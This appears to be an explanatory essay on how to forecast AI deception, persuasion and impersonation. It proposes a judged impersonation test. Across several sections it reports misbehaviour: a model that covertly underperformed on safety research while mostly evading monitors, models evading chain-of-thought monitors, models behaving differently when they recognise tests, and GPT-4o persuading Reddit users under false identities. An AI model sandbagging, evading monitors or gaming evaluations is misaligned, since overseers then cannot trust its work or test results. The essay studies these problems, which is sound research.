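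Task length doesn't measure deception, although a system that can work alone for longer has more opportunities to mislead the people it works for. The panel's experience mainly shows that one new model can deliver most of a year's expected progress, so an annual survey could miss a sudden gain in persuasion or impersonation.

### Where the forecasts stand

Prediction markets offer odds on several kinds of deception. In June 2026 AI Digest listed an 85% chance of superhuman persuasion, apparently by the early 2030s, and a 16% chance that Anthropic's Claude sabotages its users, apparently by January 2027. The list doesn't define either event. "Sabotage" could mean deliberately destroying a user's files or quietly doing a job badly, and the second is much harder to prove.

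Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor (a person or program that checks the model's behaviour) can read this reasoning for signs of deception. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that models would come to rely less on readable reasoning. According to the news site Transformer, this shift happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra months earlier than the scenario predicted.

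| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Altman, 2023: superhuman persuasion comes well before superhuman general intelligence | Looks right for text chats, unsettled otherwise |
| Survey respondents, 2025: 40% that OpenAI reports High persuasion risk that year | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: models rely less on readable reasoning | Right, but too late by some months |
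| Forecasting panel, 2026: AI completes tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year | Almost certainly too low |
| Market traders, 2026: 85% for superhuman persuasion | Open |
| Market traders, 2026: 16% that Claude sabotages its users | Open |

### A date needs a judge

Whether forecasts about portraits, voices and code came true depended on who judged the work, so a forecast about deception should specify who has to be deceived. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were similar to those of non-experts. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommend turning each prediction into a claim that evidence could refute. In their view, Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing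 test by 2029 needed no change, but someone who predicts an "Omega point" in 2040 has to explain what would count as one.

Precise rules can also produce silly results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that traders have coined a rude word for someone who is essentially right about an event but loses the bet on a technicality. The question about OpenAI's persuasion score was precise and had a named judge, but it failed because the judge stopped judging. Armstrong and Sotala write that people can keep clarifying a prediction until it becomes a hundred pages of special cases.

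They suggest stopping once both sides agree on what they really disagree about. For fakes, the disagreement was usually over who judged and how the items were chosen, so a forecaster should settle those points before refining the deadline. The forecaster should also pick a judge who is independent of the company being tested.

### Weak tests understate ability

A written persona doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, and measured persuasiveness may be just as sensitive to how researchers set up the test. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, which placed at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users. Linch compares the two results and takes them as a sign that laboratory tests miss some of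 what models can do. But OpenAI measured contractors' ratings, while the Zurich researchers measured whether people changed their minds, so better elicitation may explain only part of the gap.

The Zurich accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Most laboratories wouldn't allow such lies in an experiment, but a fraudster or propagandist wouldn't hesitate to tell them. Ethical limits can therefore make deception easier to detect in a test than in practice.

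This argument can excuse any failure. If a model does badly, someone can always say that a better prompt would have worked, and then no test could show that AI lacks an ability. It's also unclear whether the experiment in which the slowed-down AI only tied with the debaters was a poor test of the AI or a fair test of its arguments. A forecast can avoid both disputes by fixing in advance how much preparation the AI gets and which conditions apply. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, says a precise forecast also has to limit what the AI may spend on computing for a task. She suggests a limit of roughly what a person would charge for it.

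Preparation doesn't help if the model is deliberately underperforming. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

### Judges can improve too

Many forecasters expected AI text to become undetectable because they assumed that models would improve while detectors stayed the same. Anyone who forecasts that AI will deceive people by a certain date may be making the same mistake, because people could learn a persuasive chatbot's typical tactics or use another AI to check its claims.

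So far, there is little sign that unaided listeners can detect deception by AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues compared how many of a persuader's claims were false with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, so listeners barely noticed the false claims. False claims were also about as strongly associated with changing people's minds as true ones. Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, so even a perfect detector of AI text might not help much.

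A listener with a good fact-checking program might do much better, since the researchers were able to check the claims after the conversations. Most people don't check every claim a chat partner makes, and they would need the program to check 37 in a quarter of an hour. A forecast should therefore specify what tools the judge has. "People will be unable to tell when an AI is lying" could be true of people working unaided but not of the same people using software.

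### Ability and use

Convincing fakes did not disrupt elections as people had predicted, and persuasive chatbots may not either. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the US midterms and found almost none. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of them replied.

The experiments help to show how much that matters. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, about what the AI achieved in the laboratory, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been

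0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

on a scale of 100. Most of it would probably have faded, too. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.)

Tadepalli thinks the experiments make persuasion artificially easy, because people who sign up for a study have already agreed to pay attention. The same caution applies to an experiment in which the AI raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p, while professional canvassers increased it by 7p. The AI's effect was three times as large, but people may be much more careful with larger sums of their own money.

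The evidence from the midterms has weaknesses. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have helped Republicans beat their polls, since they paid for most of the AI advertising, but many other things can make polls wrong. Discovered influence operations may also be the clumsiest ones. None of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on such uses of its models had reached much of an audience, but a more skilful one might have gone undetected.

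Inattention also protects people much less from being misled by an AI system they supervise, because reading its work is their job. A forecast about voters and a forecast about supervisors can therefore have different outcomes, even for the same model and skill.

### Where the comparison with fakes breaks down

Monitors may have an advantage over the judges in most experiments with fakes, who saw only the finished product, such as a photograph. A monitor may be able to read a model's chain of thought, and researchers can sometimes examine its internal workings.

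The advantage of seeing a model's reasoning may be shrinking. According to Transformer, an OpenAI safety researcher said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in readable reasoning, for which he saw no good substitute. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning, though mostly when researchers had told them to. OpenAI found no sign that the models were hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that can do a task without writing much leaves little for a monitor to read. Forecasters should therefore specify whether the judge sees only a model's answers or its reasoning too.

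A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it might be under evaluation. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that this made the test results much less informative. When such a model behaves honestly in a test, it may be honest or it may have noticed the test. Deception is easier to interpret because it at least shows that the model can deceive its judges.

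The hardest problem is that a model's everyday work comes with no answer key. In an experiment with fakes, researchers know which items are fake, so they can calculate the judges' detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a monitor flags 20 of 1,000 pieces of a model's everyday work as dishonest. Without another way to find out which pieces were dishonest, nobody can calculate either rate, and the monitor might have caught all the dishonest work or hardly any of it.

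Fact-checkers can establish that a statement is false, but a false statement may be a mistake rather than deception. Deception is even harder to identify in poor work, because a model that can't do a task and a model that won't try may produce the same result. Researchers can create known cases of deception by instructing a model to deceive, as OpenAI did when it tested whether models could evade monitoring. But a monitor that catches instructed deception may not catch a model that deceives without being told to, because the two may produce different evidence.

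### A question about impersonation

Impersonation is the easiest of the four abilities to turn into a forecasting question, because in that case the researchers know the answer. The question could be whether, before 1 January 2029, an AI system will be able to impersonate particular people in text chats so well that those who know them can't tell. Its rules might be as follows.

| Term | Rule |
| --- | --- |
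| Judge | 900 adults, ten for each of 90 people. Each judge has known the person for at least a year |
| Duration | One live chat of 15 minutes, with no contact by other means |
| Warning | Judges know that they may be talking to an AI, and earn a bonus for a correct verdict |
| Base rate | Half the chats are with the AI and half with the real person, and the judges know this |
| Elicitation | An independent team has a month, 5,000 of each person's messages (with consent) and a computing budget per chat equal to an actor's fee |
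| Margin | The 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy lies entirely below 55% |
| Not tested | No published experiment meets these rules by the deadline, or the AI fails because it refuses to impersonate anyone |

The margin has no lower limit, unlike the one in an equivalence test, because an AI that fools its judges more often than not should pass. Dropping the lower limit also reduces the sample. To have an 80% chance of passing when the judges really are guessing, the researchers need

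n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620

independent verdicts. The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of passing, and the other numbers are the same as for an equivalence test.

Ten friends of the same person don't give ten independent verdicts, however, because some people are easier to imitate than others. If the correlation between such verdicts is 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the sample by

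1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

which brings it to about 900. The 0.05 is a guess, and a small pilot study could replace it with a measurement. Each of the 90 people would have to take part in five real chats, which would take an hour and a quarter.

The researchers should also check that the judges can catch a bad impostor. In another 100 chats, a stranger who knows only the person's name, job and home town could impersonate them. If the judges' balanced accuracy in these chats is below 70%, the judges probably aren't trying or don't know the person well enough, and the experiment doesn't count.

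A pass should count even if the team had less time or fewer messages than the rules allow, since more of either would hardly have made the AI do worse. A failure should count only if the team had everything on the list, and even then it wouldn't show that the AI is safe. If judges who expected an impostor were right 70% of the time about both the AI and the real people, the AI would still fool them 30% of the time, and a fraudster's targets, unlike these judges, usually have no warning.

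Forecasters should give two probabilities, one that somebody runs a valid experiment by the deadline and one that the AI passes if they do. Suppose a forecaster says 30% and 60%. If nobody runs the experiment, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second gets no score. Under rules that counted "not tested" as "no", the forecaster would give a single probability of 18% (0.3 × 0.6) and get an excellent score of 0.03, even though nobody had measured the AI's ability.
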